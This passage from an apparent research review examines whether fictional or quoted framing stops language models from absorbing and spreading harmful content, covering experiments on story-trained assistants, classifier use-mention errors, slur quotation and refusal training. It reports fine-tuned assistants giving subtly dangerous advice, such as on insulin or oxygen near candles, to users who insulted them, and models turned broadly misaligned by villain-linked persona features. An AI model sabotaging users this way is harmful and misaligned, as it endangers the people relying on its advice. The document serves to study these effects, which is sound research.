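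The effect depended on an artificial setup. It disappeared without the two prefixes, or when Roger did not freeze half of the network during the penalty phase. It appeared in only some of the models he tried, and only when the passwords he held back made up less than a quarter of the total. Even then, the probabilities rose only temporarily during the last phase. In *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023), his post about the experiment, he calls this a "worst-case toy setting", though he expects larger networks to depend less on the freezing.

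The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can teach a model something about the text it discourages, but not how often this happens in practice. It is most relevant to secrets that appear in training only as examples of what the model must never write, such as a leaked password or an unpatched security flaw. Roger points out that a penalty can also make tokens suspiciously improbable, so someone with access to the model's probabilities could look for those tokens and reconstruct the text from them.

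Torvek's speech would be different, because if developers penalized it during assistant training, the model would already have learned it from the novel, the newspaper and the lesson, and learned how such speeches generally sound from many other texts. Roger makes the same distinction about users who get chatbots to write forbidden material. He thinks they are probably getting around the later training to reach an ability the model already had, rather than one it learned from the penalty.

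## When characters' speech changes how the assistant behaves

Novelists rarely put a warning on a villain's speech; they attribute it to him and let readers judge it. Premise 3 holds for fiction only if a model learns what a character says and does without changing how it behaves in ordinary chats. Researchers tested this in several experiments in 2026, using characters' behaviour and beliefs, and in most of them the assistant changed.

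### Harmful advice after an insult

*Story Imprinting* provides the most direct test. The researchers had a language model write thousands of short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday task, such as planning a trip. In most of the stories, both people are polite throughout and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. All the characters are human, and the narration includes no commentary on their actions.

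The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three sets of 6,000 stories, containing 0, 100 and 2,000 sabotage stories respectively. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes one. In training, the harmful advice therefore appeared only as a character's words in a story the user had requested.

For the test, another language model played a user who wanted help with one of twelve problems, such as adjusting an insulin dose or dealing with a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The problems were more serious than anything in the stories. For each version of the model, the user stayed polite in 720 conversations and insulted the assistant once in each of another 720.

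After training on 100 sabotage stories, which made up 1.7% of the training data, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations with a rude user. The rate was 0.9% after training on benign stories alone and 0.3% before any fine-tuning. With a polite user, the model trained on 100 sabotage stories never gave harmful advice. The share of conversations in which the assistant confidently gave dangerous advice rose from 9.1% with 100 sabotage stories to 27.5% with 2,000.

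This is leakage, because nobody in the test asked for a story. The test did share one cue with the stories, since the user was rude like the rude character, but any angry customer could provide that cue.

The 16% probably includes some cases of a different failing, where the assistant drops good advice to placate an angry user. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test with fixed messages. In one scenario, the user mentions using supplemental oxygen in the evenings and asks about Thai food. The user then insults the assistant's writing style and asks whether to read by an LED candle or a wax one. The assistant has no earlier advice about candles to take back, and the question doesn't favour either answer.

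In this test, GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the dangerous option. The version trained on 2,000 did so in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the scenario. The clearest evidence for GPT-4.1 therefore comes from a training set in which a third of the stories showed sabotage. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, recommended the dangerous option to rude users in 3.2% to 21.5% of cases after training on only 100 sabotage stories, but it also made some of these mistakes after training on benign stories alone.

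### Preferences that no character states

The assistant's behavior can change even when a character says nothing objectionable. In another experiment from the same work, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets and never mentions disliking them, but the narrator hints at the dislike by describing fingers that pause over the keys or a tightening grip on a pen. Two language models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any in which the narration stated the preference outright.

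Before training, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 36% of the time. After training on 4,000 stories in which the helper seemed to like spreadsheets, it did so 66% of the time. The figure was 16% after stories in which the helper seemed to dislike them, and 43% after stories with neutral narration. The training also affected choices between tasks that were not in the stories. The model chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books and films 61% of the time when the helper in its training stories had seemed to like spreadsheets, compared with 32% when the helper had seemed to dislike them.

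A novelist can convey contempt for the Ostrel in the same way, through a character who counts his change twice after serving one of them. A filter for hateful words would not flag such a scene. The experiment shows that a model can pick up an attitude that appears only in the narration, but it involved a mild preference about work, so it doesn't show that prejudice transfers as easily.

### Bees and crows

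A novel's characters can't all influence the assistant equally, since they often behave in opposite ways. To find out which ones matter most, the researchers gave two kinds of character different harmless quirks, which they call tracers. Whenever someone told them not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. Assistants don't normally mention either animal when given an instruction, so its appearance in a chat shows which kind of character the behaviour came from.

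Researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about each kind of character. Half of the stories included the quirk. They also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn. Then, in the middle of an ordinary conversation, an automated user told the assistant not to do something.

The assistant showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers call the assistant's tendency to pick up more from characters who resemble it the affinity effect. The helpful character's quirk was also more common when the other character was sarcastic, secretly gave harmful advice, or was polite but acted as an equal or as the person seeking help. The gap was smallest with the help-seeker, at about 30% to 20%. GPT-4.1 had lower rates overall, but the helpful character's quirk was still more common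 in the three pairings that the researchers repeated.

The model had also learned the dismissive character's quirk. When a system message told the assistant to be dismissive, it mainly produced that quirk, and a sarcastic assistant likewise produced the sarcastic character's quirk. System messages describing a saboteur or an equal had weaker effects and mostly suppressed the helpful character's quirk. A low rate in ordinary chats can therefore mean that the model has learned a behaviour but shows it mainly when given a suitable persona.

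*Story Imprinting* explains the transfer through the model's internal state. Just after a user forbids something, this state resembles the model's state at the same moment in the stories, especially if the earlier conversation involved a polite helper. Training has connected that state to bees, so bees become likely in the chat as well. The results are hard to explain by word patterns alone, because if the model had only learned that "bees" tends to follow "don't", it would not matter whether the character saying it had been helpful.

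If this is right, premise 1 needs to be amended. The model ties the behaviour to its context, but that context includes the character's manner as well as the fact that the text is a story, and the same manner is present whenever the assistant is being helpful. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans, which also suggests that a character's manner matters more than whether the character is an AI or a human.

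The finding does not fit easily with Anthropic's view that assistant training mainly selects one learned character. When a model writes insecure code in the assistant's own turn, that is evidence that the assistant is the kind of character who does such things. A story about a stranger who likes bees is not evidence about the assistant's character, because the assistant is only the story's author.

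### Stories as plain documents

In these experiments, the stories appeared as the assistant's own replies to a user. One could object that the researchers had directly trained the assistant to produce the behaviour, though inside quotation marks, and that a novel in the pre-training data would not have this effect.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the same kinds of paired stories, presented as plain text with no user or assistant. They created an assistant character at test time by starting the prompt with sample dialogues. One set featured a polite and helpful AI assistant, and another featured Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television.

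The helpful persona showed the helpful character's quirk more often than the rival's in all five pairings. Fred picked up more from the dismissive and sarcastic characters than from the helper, but more from the helper than from the equal or the help-seeker. Neither persona had existed during training. The chat format is therefore not necessary for the affinity effect, and a character's behaviour can carry over to a persona invented after training.

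However, the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with other text in proportions more like those of pre-training, whereas simple quirks in the chat models had persisted after mixing with ordinary conversations. For every pair, the base model also showed the quirk less than 10% of the time when the prohibition came in the user's first message. This version of the experiment used only harmless tracers, so it doesn't show that plain documents can teach an assistant to sabotage people. It removes one objection to applying the results to novels, but any one kind of story makes up a small share of real training data, which is still a good reason to expect smaller effects.

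### Obvious villains and kindly characters

Torvek shouts at a crowd and wants to drive people from their homes. He has little in common with an assistant that explains spreadsheets, so by the affinity effect he should influence it less than a helpful character would. This is an extrapolation, because none of the characters in *Story Imprinting* was an obvious villain. The dismissive helper, who came closest to being openly unpleasant, still passed on his quirk in about one conversation in ten.

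Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about villains in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They looked for the internal features that made models broadly hostile after training on bad advice. Strengthening one such feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web pages for those that activated these features most. Many of the top pages were about dark fictional characters, manipulation and domination, including character descriptions from fan sites. Others were sarcastic opinion pieces.

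Text about villains seems to be at least one source of hostile behavior in an assistant. But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on pages about villains, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. The researchers then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with far less incoherence. For Gemma 3 under the same settings, questions and answers inspired by randomly chosen pages produced 4.0% misaligned answers, compared with 10.4% for those inspired by the villain pages.

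Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already knows the villain from pre-training, and the new examples attach him to the assistant's role. If so, training on text about Torvek would give a model a character to imitate, but something else would have to make the assistant imitate him. The result is not conclusive. Training on web pages damaged the models' ability to answer questions, and incoherent answers could not count as misaligned, so the damage may have hidden some of the effect. It is also unclear whether the question-and-answer layout or the machine-written wording caused the difference. The stories in *Story Imprinting* were also machine-written, so human-written fiction might change the assistant's behavior less than they did.

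A kindly character who says something harmful is a more worrying case. Suppose Torvek's novel also has a village schoolmaster, patient and well read, who helps everyone with their letters. Whenever somebody mentions the price of bread, he sighs and says that things were better before the Ostrel came. He resembles an assistant in nearly every respect, and his remark has a clear trigger. The helpers who turned to sabotage in *Story Imprinting* also combined a pleasant manner with one bad habit. The researchers also paired unhelpful characters with one another, and in those pairings the sarcastic character and the polite saboteur generally influenced the assistant more than the dismissive one did. They trained only one model for each pairing, but the result fits the idea that a disagreeable manner limits a character's influence on the assistant more than harmfulness does.

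Even a character's social standing can affect whether the assistant picks up the character's quirk. The researchers wrote stories with placeholders for a university's name, on a sweatshirt or a mug, and filled in either famous universities or less prestigious ones. The stories otherwise came from the same pool. GPT-4.1 showed the quirk of the characters from famous universities in 49.6% of conversations and the quirk of the characters from less prestigious ones in 21.7%.

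The same method also changed the model's stated moral views. Some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today. The assistant favoured the future in 54.8% of its free-form answers when the characters from famous universities did, in 21.1% when those characters favoured the present, and in 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random. The effect of prestige was less clear in a test where the model chose between two charities. Training with randomly assigned universities raised the share of future-focused choices from 16.3% to 69.2%, close to the 71.8% for the version in which the prestigious characters favoured the future. Training on characters' arguments can evidently change a model's answers considerably, regardless of who makes them.

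Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that citing well-known or invented sources for false claims made little difference. However, their documents all supported one claim, whereas these stories gave the model two sides to choose between. A novel in which a respected professor blames the Ostrel and a shabby clerk defends them is closer to these stories.

People who prepare training data are likely to worry about Torvek when they should worry about the schoolmaster. Torvek's speech is full of words that filters detect, and a teacher knows to put a warning on it. The schoolmaster's remark contains no insult and would probably pass an automatic classifier.

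### The same thoughts in four presentations

The story experiments compare characters with one another. To measure how much attribution itself protects a model, researchers need to train models on the same words with and without attribution. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, did this with sentences about everyday setbacks and successes.

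Wu and colleagues started from a theory by Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy. It holds that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes many reactions, including what people notice, how they cope and how they explain events. The researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from each of six core beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they trained a separate version of a model on about 340 reactions. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

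The test was a questionnaire that clinicians had written. It describes a situation, asks a question about it and offers six replies, one for each belief. The researchers did not have the model write anything. For each reply r in context c, they computed the average log-probability of its tokens:

score(r | c) = (1/|r|) Σ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice. Before training, the models chose a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, or one in six. The main results concern five kinds of question not covered in training, such as how the person would cope or why the event happened.

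The researchers presented the training sentences in four ways. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the trained belief on kinds of question it wasn't trained on.

| Presentation of the sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies in a conversation | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| The thoughts of another person, Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
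| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned to predict the sentences about equally well in all four presentations. Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet examples best, but what it learned from them spread least. The frame therefore changed how far the learning spread, and the differences in the table don't simply reflect how much the models learned.

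But the frame did not stop the spread. If attribution worked as premise 3 requires, the figures for Sam's thoughts would be close to zero. Instead, they are 75% to 81% of the figures for the model's own replies. The worksheet is most like the history teacher's lesson sheet, because both present sentences as examples to study, but it still left 51% to 61% of the effect.

The thought record spread less than Sam's thoughts did, even though it is also written in the first person, so saying "I" can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reactions spread most when the model produces them as its own replies. But the four presentations also differ in layout, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of layout from the effect of whose thoughts they are.

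Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam somewhat more than their judgements about themselves, and models trained on their own replies changed their judgements about themselves more. This other effect of attribution was small, an interaction of only 2.3 to 3.8 points. Judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed nearly as much as those about Sam. Models trained on Sam's thoughts that he is incapable mostly became more likely to attribute such thoughts to anyone.

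Framing made a much bigger difference in prompts than in training. When Liu and colleagues presented reckless advice as documents in prompts, it had almost no effect on Gemini's replies. In training, even the most effective frame only about halved the effect. This may be because a model can use the frame in a prompt to determine its response to the text, while training makes the text more probable in any frame. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, so this is tentative.

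Wu and colleagues also found changes outside the questionnaire. On factual questions that both groups could answer correctly, models trained on their own replies written from the belief that they were incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on the opposite belief. This shows that such a belief can affect useful work, but not that Sam's thoughts would have affected behaviour in the same way. The negative beliefs did not make the models behave badly in general. The models still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests, and at most 0.1% of their answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned.

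The researchers also found that replacing some of the training sentences with ones expressing a different belief made the original belief less distinct than replacing them with neutral ones did. This is mildly reassuring about novels, because one in which other characters contradict Torvek may dilute his outlook more than one in which they talk about the weather. But the belief tested was self-doubt, which is very different from contempt for a neighbouring people, and nobody has run the same comparison with hateful beliefs.

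### Depictions of AI in pre-training

Most of these experiments used a few hundred to a few thousand examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, roughly 1% of them from invented documents about AI systems behaving badly or well. In scenarios with two options, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time. Documents about bad AI systems raised this to 51%, and documents about good ones lowered it to 9%. The bad examples had no effect on scenarios from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After assistant training, the model trained on good examples still did much better than the ordinary one, while the model trained on bad examples no longer did worse. The researchers trained each version only once, but the study shows that descriptions of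 others' conduct can influence a model even among hundreds of billions of other tokens.

Long fiction worked much less well in the same study. One collection consisted of classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a virtuous AI companion. Tice and colleagues suggest it worked less well because much of a story is about scenery, plot and other people, so fewer of its tokens concern the AI's behaviour. The short documents also resembled the test questions more closely. Both explanations would also apply to a villain, so one speech in a long novel is less likely to change an assistant noticeably.

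### Traits without the words

All these studies track traits and beliefs, and none measured whether a model repeats a character's lines. The assistant's dangerous advice about insulin could not have been quoted from stories about trips and household projects. None of the 576 replies in Wu and colleagues' questionnaire appeared word for word in the training text. The results therefore count against the part of premise 3 about conduct, but leave the part about speech largely untested.

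The stories' language may also have leaked into the chat replies. The fine-tuned Kimi models occasionally responded to a forbidden action with narrated prose, as if the chat had turned into one of the training stories. GPT-4.1 hardly ever did this. The researchers excluded the narrated replies from their counts because they were not normal chat answers.

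## Which harms survive quotation and fiction

An actor who delivers Torvek's speech on stage threatens nobody, but if the script gave a real person's home address, anyone in the audience could write it down and use it. Such cases are a problem for Premise 4 of the argument for protection, which is that when a prompt supplies a frame, the model refuses or the frame makes its output harmless.

Quotation or fiction may remove some harms and leave others, depending on how the words do harm. An address harms by giving information, while a threat harms because somebody means it. Some words, such as slurs, wound people by being said. Words can also persuade people to believe or do something bad.

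### Information in a character's mouth

Suppose a character in a novel mentions that the man next door keeps a spare key under a blue flowerpot, and the novelist's own neighbour really keeps one there. A burglar can use that sentence as easily as one in a letter. He has less reason to believe it because it appears in fiction, but he can check by looking under the flowerpot.

Readers also have some reason to trust the facts in a story. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, points out that the Sherlock Holmes stories refer to the real London. Conan Doyle made no mistake by inventing a detective, but he would have made one if he had sent Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route. A realistic novel could be just as accurate about poisons or locks.

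Harmful information also survives when the frame is an innocent task. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, put 1,357 harmful passages into nine everyday tasks, such as translating or summarising, and tested nine models. On average, translation led to harmful output for about 51% of the passages. A passage led to harmful output in an average of about four of the nine tasks with Qwen3, but only 0.18 tasks with Llama 3.

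Dangerous instructions are just as dangerous in translation. But the passages also included hateful and violent text, which a court or a historian may need translated accurately. Chu and colleagues mostly used an automatic moderation classifier to identify harmful outputs, and it did not account for the reader's purpose. The 51% therefore includes both cases where the frame made no difference and cases where it might have made the output acceptable.

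### Pretended threats and borrowed words

Fictional and quoted frames work best against harms that depend on someone performing an act with the words, such as asserting, threatening or inciting. For example, an actor whose character threatens to sue his landlord isn't threatening any landlord in the audience.

Searle's account of fiction as pretended assertion explains why. He compares a *New York Times* report about property taxes with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which an officer is pottering around a Dublin garden. The reporter commits herself to the truth of her sentences, and readers can fault her if she has no evidence or doesn't believe them. Murdoch makes none of these commitments, because the conventions of fiction suspend them.

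Pretending still involves a real act. Someone who pretends to hit a man really moves his arm, and a novelist who pretends to assert something really writes the sentence. Pretence can therefore remove harms that depend on the writer's commitment, but not harms that require only the sentence, as with the one about the flowerpot.

Fiction can also contain genuine assertions and references. Searle takes the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be a genuine assertion by Tolstoy. A novel can also refer to the real London. Torvek's speech attacks nobody real because the Ostrel don't exist. If a user asks for a new villain who denounces an actual people, the villain's assertions are still pretended, but the text refers to that people as directly as a newspaper would.

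Quotation suspends an act differently, by separating the person who speaks from the person who is responsible. The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles, which Gill (2023) explains in *Footing*. The animator voices the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose beliefs or feelings they express. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a press secretary who delivers a speechwriter's words on behalf of a head of state.

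When the history teacher reads Torvek's speech aloud, she is the animator and the novelist is the author, but nobody in the classroom is the principal. In *Forms of Talk*, Goffman (1981) calls someone like Torvek a figure, who is present only in the world the speaker is telling about.

A model that recites Torvek's original speech is in much the same position as the teacher, but one that writes a new monologue is more like the speechwriter, because it composes the words. This weakens the analogy behind premise 4, since actors and teachers usually voice texts that already exist. Somebody else could also adopt the new monologue as his own speech.

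People can also use attribution to do something they would rather not do openly. In an example from Gill, a patient who has had blood transfusions tells her doctor that her children keep asking whether she has had an AIDS test. This lets her raise the subject without presenting the worry as hers. Someone could accuse the Ostrel in the same way, by reporting that "people in the village" blame them for the harvest. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that mentioning words can hide a speaker's true intention.

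### Slurs inside quotation marks

If a boy reads a swearword aloud from a book at dinner, his grandmother may wince even though she knows he is only reading. Slurs can have this effect much more strongly. In 2013, the philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore used the effect to argue against theories that slurs are offensive because of their meaning.

Anderson and Lepore started from the idea that quoting a word makes its meaning inert, because the word is then only an object of discussion. If slurs offended through a contemptuous meaning, quoting them should make them inoffensive. But quoted slurs can still cause offence. Anderson and Lepore concluded that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that quoting one still breaks the prohibition.

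One objection to the prohibition theory is that if saying a slur is what offends, quoting it should be about as bad as using it. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019) found in *How bad is it to report a slur?* that indirect reports made slurs less offensive but not inoffensive, and they take this as evidence against the theory.

In *Slurs in quarantine*, Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of reporting Italian slurs and other insults: full quotation, mixed quotation with marks around only the offensive phrase, and indirect speech with no marks. All three reduced perceived offensiveness without removing it. Indirect speech was more offensive than full quotation for slurs, but not for other insults. The researchers suggest that speakers use quotation marks to dissociate themselves from a slur.

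Defenders of the meaning theories can also argue that a word's meaning still has an effect when the word is quoted. "'Torvek' has six letters" is a sentence about a name, but anyone who has read the novel will still think of the dictator. A quoted slur can bring its contemptuous meaning to mind in the same way.

Gray (2024), in *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances*, separates affective offence, an emotional reaction, from moral offence, and argues that the prohibition theory accounts only for the first. A person who quotes a slur does not direct listeners' attention to the group, but the quotation can still cause moral offence because the original speaker used the word to refer to people. If Gray is right, a slur quoted from an invented villain should cause less moral offence than one quoted from a real politician, because nobody used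 the villain's slur about anyone. The emotional reaction could be just as strong.

Philosophers still disagree about why slurs offend. Stojnić and Lepore (2025) emphasise that merely producing a slur is often taboo, while Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that it offends because people recognise a particular word. Beaver and Stanley call slurs "hyper-projective" because some of their effects persist under quotation, which normally blocks a word's implications. For premise 4, the cause matters less than whether quoted slurs can still offend, and these philosophers largely agree that they can. The experiments also show that a frame reduces the offence.

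This harm is also easier to avoid than the others. Gray describes a growing practice of replacing some of a slur's letters with asterisks or using a phrase such as "the n-word". A model can do the same in a story or a lesson and lose very little. But this doesn't prevent hateful speech that contains no slurs. Torvek, for example, could blame the Ostrel for the harvest in polite language.

### Persuasion through a story

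A fictional detective who swears by cold baths may lead a few readers to try one, although neither he nor his author has recommended anything to them. Searle accepts that fiction can have such effects. He thinks almost any important work of fiction conveys a serious message through its pretended assertions, but says there is no general theory of how this works.

Torvek's speech could therefore persuade someone even though nobody asserts it. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* reports evidence that hostile descriptions can turn people against an unfamiliar group. In its experiments, people who read descriptions of such a group that used animal slurs were more willing to endorse harming its members than a control group was. They also thought that the members felt fewer desirable emotions and more undesirable ones, and these judgements predicted the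 endorsement of harm. The experiments compared texts with and without slurs, so they don't show how much a fictional frame would have weakened the effect.

*How Quotation Types Shape Classic Novel Reading in Chinese* reviews research in which direct speech engaged readers' emotions more strongly than indirect speech with the same content. A newspaper that prints Torvek's own sentences might then move its readers more than one that only reports his accusation. Cepollaro and colleagues found the reverse for slurs, where exact quotation was less offensive than an indirect report that kept the word. So quoting someone directly could make a passage less offensive but more persuasive, although stronger emotions don't always change people's minds.

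The harm probably depends largely on what else the frame contains. The history lesson explains how the speech manipulates its audience, and the novel may show what happened to the people the crowd drove out. A request for only a monologue produces the persuasive speech without the explanation or the consequences. A good rebuttal might reduce the harm, but presenting the speech as fiction does not clearly do so.

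### A monologue posted alone

Suppose a user asks for a monologue in which an invented villain denounces a real minority. The model writes it as part of a scene in which the villain's sister argues back. The user then posts only the villain's lines on a forum, without the villain's name.

Searle holds that the writer's intention makes a text fiction, so the same sentences can be a pretended denunciation in the scene and a real one on the forum. In Goffman's terms, the user who posts them voices words that the model composed. If he presents them as his own opinion, he is also the principal, and the real minority faces a sincere attack.

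People can recognise quotation or fiction without any visible sign, but only if they already know the context. Goffman notes that if someone asks us what another person said, we can answer "Shut the window" without anyone taking it as an order. Members of a fan forum might similarly recognise a famous villain's speech as fiction, but nobody will recognise a monologue that a model has just written.

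The case is hard because the scene was fiction when the model wrote it, and most people who ask for such scenes presumably want a scene. Premise 4 is true of the conversation but no longer holds for the post. Pretence was supposed to be most effective against sincere threats and accusations, but it protects people from them only while the words stay in the story. A writer can make the speech less useful outside the story by tying it to invented people and events, but this is weak protection because anyone can replace "the Ostrel" with another name in a few seconds.

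### Classifiers that flag the reply

Researchers who test a model on thousands of prompts usually use a classifier to evaluate the responses. Many classifiers have labeled text without much regard to who endorses it. Gligorić and colleagues measured this in 2024 with their pairs of hateful or false claims and replies to them. Experts wrote the replies to hateful claims, while social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to false claims about COVID-19.

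When asked directly whether a text used or mentioned the problematic language, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. When asked whether the text was itself hateful or misinforming, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-4 was the best of the systems tested. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, flagged 20.0% of the replies to hate, and one fake-news classifier flagged 97.9% of the replies to misinformation.

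GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the answers whose mentions it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.5% of the rest. The rate also varied with the group under discussion. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of answers that defended Jewish people and 1.2% of those that defended women.

Errors were more common in answers that contained quotation marks, even though the marks ought to make mention easier to recognise. Among answers to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. For answers to hate, the rates were 28.6% and 7.2%, but there may have been only seven quoted answers in that group, since all the rates for them are multiples of one seventh. Gligorić and colleagues think people tend to quote word for word when the language is more severe.

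The researchers then explained the use-mention distinction to GPT-4 in the prompt. They defined both terms, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples, and asked the model to reason step by step. The share of replies to hate speech that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share for replies to misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. GPT-4 still detected 77.6% of real hate speech, down from 80.0%, and 89.6% of real misinformation, down from 92.0%. At least part of the problem was therefore a lack of instructions on how to treat quoted words.

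Later research also documents the opposite error, in which real abuse is judged harmless. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple word-based classifiers on misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The test contained 72 real uses of slurs and 72 replies condemning them, with the slurs masked so that the classifiers had to rely on the surrounding words. The best classifier correctly labeled all 72 replies harmless, but it also labeled 14 of the real uses harmless. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, also lists hateful comments that pass as counterspeech as a type of error.

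A choice between "harmful" and "harmless" may be too coarse. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, distinguishes eight contexts for a slur, including quotation, counterspeech, sarcasm, discussion of the word itself and a recollection of hearing it.

### Counting harm in both directions

These errors can seriously distort an evaluation of a model's own writing. Suppose a model produces 1,000 texts, of which 50 are hateful and 950 quote hateful claims to reject them. At GPT-4's original rates, the classifier would flag 40 of the hateful texts and wrongly flag about 84 others. The evaluation would report about 124 hateful texts instead of 50, and two thirds of them would be wrongly flagged. With the added instructions, the classifier would flag about 54 texts, of which 39 would be hateful.

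A developer who acted on the first count might train the model to avoid useful answers about hate speech. Gray describes a school district in Wisconsin that made a similar mistake. It had a zero-tolerance rule on racial slurs and fired a Black security guard for telling a student not to call him one.

An evaluation that excused everything inside a fictional or quoted frame would instead undercount harm. If the model also wrote 20 stories in which a character gives working instructions for something dangerous, the evaluation would count none of them. It would also miss the monologue about a real minority, which somebody could post unchanged.

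If each framed text were scored for safety twice, once in full and once with only the quoted or spoken words, the gap between the scores would show how much of its apparent safety depends on readers seeing the whole text. The history lesson and the villain's scene would score well in full but badly with only those words. Dangerous instructions should score badly both times, because they are dangerous with or without the story around them.

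## What assistant training does with villains, quotations and transcripts

A fictional or quoted frame does not make working instructions harmless, and it cannot protect anyone from a monologue that somebody posts without the frame. In these cases, premise 4 depends on the model refusing to write the speech, or at least writing something milder. Assistant training makes refusals more common, but it need not erase what the base model learned, so how often the model refuses to write a villain's speech depends largely on how the trainers judge such requests.

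### How training shifts the odds

In a common form of assistant training, people or another model score the replies. Training then makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best possible result is

P_new(reply | prompt) ∝ P_old(reply | prompt) × exp(score / β)

where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Suppose a user asks for a speech against the Ostrel, and the old model would write it 90% of the time and refuse 10% of the time. If a refusal scores 5β higher than the speech, training multiplies the odds of refusal by e⁵, or about 148, and the new model refuses 94% of the time. The speech still has a probability of 6%. Training can make a reply extremely rare, but no finite score brings its probability to zero.

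Suppose the user wants the same speech for a play, and the scorers prefer a refusal by only β because they think playwrights should get help. With the same starting odds, the new model refuses 23% of the time. The old model knew the speech equally well in both cases. These numbers are invented and real training only approximates the formula, but a high refusal rate for plain requests is a poor guide to the rate for framed ones.

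### Heroes, egoists and villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well chat models play fictional characters. They took scenes from works such as *Les Misérables* and *East of Eden*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels, and used 200 characters from each level in the test. Each prompt told the model it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and left the model to continue.

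Other language models then looked for anything that did not fit the character and rated each lapse from 1 to 5 for severity. The score for a character was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severity ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances to go wrong in a longer dialogue.

| Moral level | Share of the full collection | Average score |
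|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in score comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish and manipulative but not necessarily malicious. The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59. At equal length, one extra point of severity lowers the score by 0.5 to 0.6, so the models played villains somewhat worse, making roughly one more minor slip per villain than per paragon.

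Among the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had higher average penalties than any others, including cruelty. Yi and colleagues also observed that models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, two fantasy rulers are supposed to test each other's weaknesses through charm and deception. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats and received 16 penalty points, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits and received 8.

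This kind of softening would have little effect on Torvek, since a man shouting at a crowd needs no subtlety. The kindly schoolmaster who sighs about the Ostrel would presumably be harder for these models to write. Individual characters don't always fit this pattern, though. Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting* and John Beecham from *The Alienist* are equally violent, but Begbie was among the easiest villains to write and Beecham was the hardest.

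General ability did not predict skill at playing villains. Yi and colleagues compared their ranking of models as villains with Arena, a leaderboard of general chatbot performance. GLM-4.6 came first for villains and tenth in Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first in Arena and came fourteenth for villains. Across the 18 entries, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero. However, all were strong models for 2025, with Arena scores within 71 points of one another, so the comparison doesn't show that a weak model would play villains as well.

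### Suppressed or never learned

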